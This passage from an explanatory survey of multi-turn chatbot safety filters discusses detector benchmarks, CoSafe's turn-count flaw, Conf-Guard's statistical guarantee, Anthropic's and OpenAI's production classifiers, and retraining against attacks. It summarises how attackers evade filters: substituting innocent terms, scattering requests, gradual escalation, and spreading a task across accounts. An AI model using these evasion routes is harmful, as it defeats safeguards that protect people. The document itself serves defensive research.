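Comparing messages with one another helps, since the full detector caught 16.5 points more attacks than the version that averages the summaries. But the averaging version still came close to Claude Opus 4.7 even though it ignores the order of the messages, so much of the detector's lead over Claude probably comes from its training on 98,626 conversations. The harmless examples in that training set came largely from the same public collections as those in the test. Hu and colleagues removed test conversations that shared an opening or closing message with the training set, but the remaining ones can still resemble the training conversations.

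### The length flaw in CoSafe

A detector can also get a perfect score without learning anything about harm. CoSafe is a public collection of attacks, and the version that *Stateful Guardrails* examines has 1,800 conversations. All 750 examples of gradual escalation have three user turns, while all 1,050 conversations in the comparison group have one. A detector that only counts user turns therefore separates the two groups perfectly, with an area under the ROC curve of 1.

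The weighted running score reached 0.9999 on this collection but fell to 0.083 when the researchers replaced the comparison group with harmless conversations of three user turns. The threshold chosen on CoSafe was just as misleading, because it flagged all 120 ordinary chats in a sample.

GPT-4o-mini scored only 0.659 on CoSafe when given the full transcripts. Many of the one-turn conversations are direct attacks, but a judge that correctly calls them harmful is marked wrong. A filter can therefore raise its score by counting turns instead of judging harm. The synthetic test in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* avoids this flaw by giving every conversation eight user turns and pairing harmful conversations with harmless ones on the same topics.

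### A statistical guarantee on missed attacks

Conf-Guard describes how to choose a threshold for whole conversations, whatever score the filter uses. The developer collects attack conversations and marks the turn at which each one succeeds. The software then looks for the least strict threshold that would have stopped enough of them in time. For a guarantee of γ with n example attacks, the threshold has to stop at least (n + 1) × γ of them. With 99 examples and a target of 95%, that is 95 attacks. By the theorem, the filter will then stop a new attack in time with a probability of at least 95%.

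The guarantee has two main conditions:

- The new attack and the examples must be exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same mix of attackers and that their order does not matter. An attacker may still adapt from one turn to the next.
- The developer must choose the scoring method without using the example attacks.

The guarantee does not limit false alarms, so a filter that ended every conversation before the first reply would satisfy it. This can happen when there are too few example attacks. With 15 attacks and a target of 95%, the software would have to stop 15.2 of the 15, which is impossible, so it blocks everything. At that target, the software needs at least 19 examples to avoid this.

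Zhang and colleagues found no violations of the guarantee across 78 combinations of filter, setting and test set. The false alarm rate depended on the attacks. When it stopped 5% of harmless conversations, the best version of Conf-Guard let through 3.8% of GPT's attacks on an ordinary target and 19.8% of the human attacks. When they calibrated the filter on some attack strategies and tested it on others, the guarantee held in most cases but not all. Developers face this situation whenever somebody invents a new attack, so the 95% guarantee may not hold against future attackers.

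### Anthropic's and OpenAI's production systems

Anthropic's first classifiers of this kind checked the user's message and the chatbot's reply separately. Attackers got around them by having the chatbot replace sensitive terms with innocent ones, so that the reply made sense only alongside the request. They also scattered a request across a long text for the chatbot to reassemble.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's solution. As the chatbot writes, a single classifier scores the reply together with the preceding conversation, so it can stop a harmful answer partway through. Paid testers looked for attacks that would work on most of eight forbidden questions. They found 13 against the older design in 695,000 queries and 2 against the new one in 226,000. At the older rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about four, so the difference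 could easily be chance. A later version of the new design had 5 in 569,000, almost the same rate as the first version, which makes a real improvement more likely.

The new classifier needed about 50% more computation than the older pair. To reduce this, Anthropic first put a lighter classifier in front of it. If the main classifier uses 1 unit of computation per exchange, the lighter one uses about a third of a unit and passes on roughly 10% of exchanges, so the average is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. Anthropic then replaced the lighter classifier with a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the chatbot already computes while writing. With this and other changes, the final system uses less than a fortieth as much computation as the first version of the new design.

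The final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a trial. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the 2025 system increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found an attack that drew detailed answers to all eight questions. This is probably the best evidence that a filter can use the conversation's context while keeping flags and refusals acceptably low. But the evidence covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and experts with automated tools had defeated an intermediate version that the paid testers could not fully break.

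Checking one conversation thoroughly does not help when a user spreads a task over several. OpenAI says in its July system card for GPT-5.6 that its automated systems look across conversations for unsafe patterns that would not be clear from any single moment. These systems address the gap that Glukhov and colleagues identified, but they would still miss a user who opened a new account for each piece of the task, unless OpenAI could link the accounts.

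The same approach could in principle detect a delusion or dependence that grows over hundreds of chats. ChatGPT's safety summaries already do something similar for self-harm and violence. But none of the detectors tested here was meant to recognise dependence or delusion, and there is no reason to expect a model trained to detect jailbreaks to flag months of affectionate agreement.

### Delay, privacy and false alarms

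A filter that follows the conversation must compute more as the conversation grows. CRA-Net itself takes only 0.2 milliseconds for eight turns, but the signals it depends on take 73 milliseconds per turn at that length. At 128 turns they take 1.7 seconds, because the software recalculates them from the start each time. Llama Guard 3 processed an entire eight-turn transcript in 84 milliseconds, so CRA-Net's small size saves little time. Developers can compute the signals in the background, but a warning may then arrive after the user has read the reply.

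Privacy is a harder problem. To detect that a chatbot has revealed too much about somebody, the filter has to keep a list of what the chatbot has revealed, and this list is a sensitive file on that person. *Stateful Guardrails* suggests keeping only the riskiest entries and letting old ones fade, mainly to save computation. This would also limit what a leak could expose, but a patient user could wait for the entries to fade. To monitor users across conversations, the company has to keep information about each of them for even longer. A short summary is less intrusive than a full transcript, but the user may not know what it contains or be able to correct it.

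False alarms depend heavily on the threshold. CRA-Net DA flagged all of the ordinary chats in one test with a threshold of 0.476, but none of 1,000 with a threshold of 0.492. A filter this sensitive to small differences in score could fail badly after a minor change in how people write. The researchers chose the second threshold using the same 1,000 chats, so the finding of zero false alarms is not an independent result.

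Even a stable filter will produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. In Zscaler's test of its detector, 42% of the conversations were attacks, and 96% of the flags were correct. If 1 conversation in 1,000 were an attack, only about 3% of the flags would be correct.

Companies can make false alarms less harmful by not blocking everything they flag. *Stateful Guardrails* recommends starting with a warning or a question about what the user wants, then moving to a more cautious model, and ending the conversation only if the risk continues. A tutoring chatbot, for example, might ask a student to show an attempt before helping further. OpenAI says its safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful cybersecurity activity as before. Because this can also affect legitimate users, the company lets them retry a blocked request on a less capable model. These responses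 seem sensible because wrongly warning a user does far less damage than wrongly banning one.

### Whether repairs last

Developers can use the failures found in conversational tests to improve a filter or the chatbot itself, as Facebook did with its Bot-Adversarial Dialogue collection. The value of the repair depends on whether it works on failures that were not found in the test.

LATTICE uses written rules to follow the whole conversation. It produced six rules from 100 labelled conversations about social situations, and these rules reached an F1 score of 91% on 652 other conversations of the same kind. The score was 86% on 100 conversations about ethics. LATTICE then searched for conversations that a general safety check flagged but its own rules did not. It found eight, generated 24 test conversations from them, and made five changes to the rules, which raised the score to 93%.

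However, the published procedure measures the improvement on the same 100 conversations in which the software found the gaps. Broadhurst and colleagues therefore showed that the rules could be fitted to a new subject, but not that the changes would help with the next one. The method also cannot find a harm that the general safety check misses.

Adding another small classifier to the BAGEL filter improved its performance on a collection of jailbreak prompts that it had not covered. The new classifier was trained on prompts from that collection, and the component that chooses a classifier for each prompt was retrained. With one classifier per prompt, the F1 score on prompts held out from training rose from 0.70 to 0.92. This is a large gain for little work, but the test prompts came from the same collection as the training prompts, and they were single messages rather than conversations.

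In *MTSA*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) retrained the chatbot instead. An attacking model held conversations of up to five turns with a small chatbot, Zephyr-7B. The researchers then trained both models on the results, and repeated this three times. They rewarded the chatbot for how the whole conversation turned out, since a harmless reply at turn 2 can still lead to a harmful one at turn 5.

The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded before and after the three rounds. The training conversations did not use the other two methods.

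| Attack method | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker from the training | 74.5 | 23.5 |
| RedQueen | 57.5 | 19.5 |
| ActorAttack | 43.5 | 12.5 |

The retraining also worked well against the two other attack methods, RedQueen and ActorAttack. The chatbot's score on a general conversation test barely changed, from 6.76 before training to 6.78 after, so it had not become safer by losing its general usefulness. Guo and colleagues call the two methods out-of-domain, but the attacker used in training relied on similar tactics, such as playing a role and splitting up a request. RedQueen and ActorAttack were also not adapted to the retrained chatbot. A harder test would be to train a new attacker against the finished model, using tactics that were absent from the original training.

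CRA-Net's developers also ran a stricter test, in which they trained it on two of three types of attack and tested it on the third. It scored 1.000 when the unfamiliar type was gradual pressure on the chatbot to comply, 0.447 when it was a forbidden task split into parts, and 0.000 when it was private information pieced together from separate facts. In the last case, the harmless conversations were about famous people such as Marie Curie. They contained more recognisable names than the harmful ones, so CRA-Net ranked every harmless conversation as more dangerous than every harmful one.

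Trained on four types of attack and tested on a fifth, the filter scored 0.628 on average. Training on more types helped, but on an unfamiliar type the filter still did not do much better than guessing.
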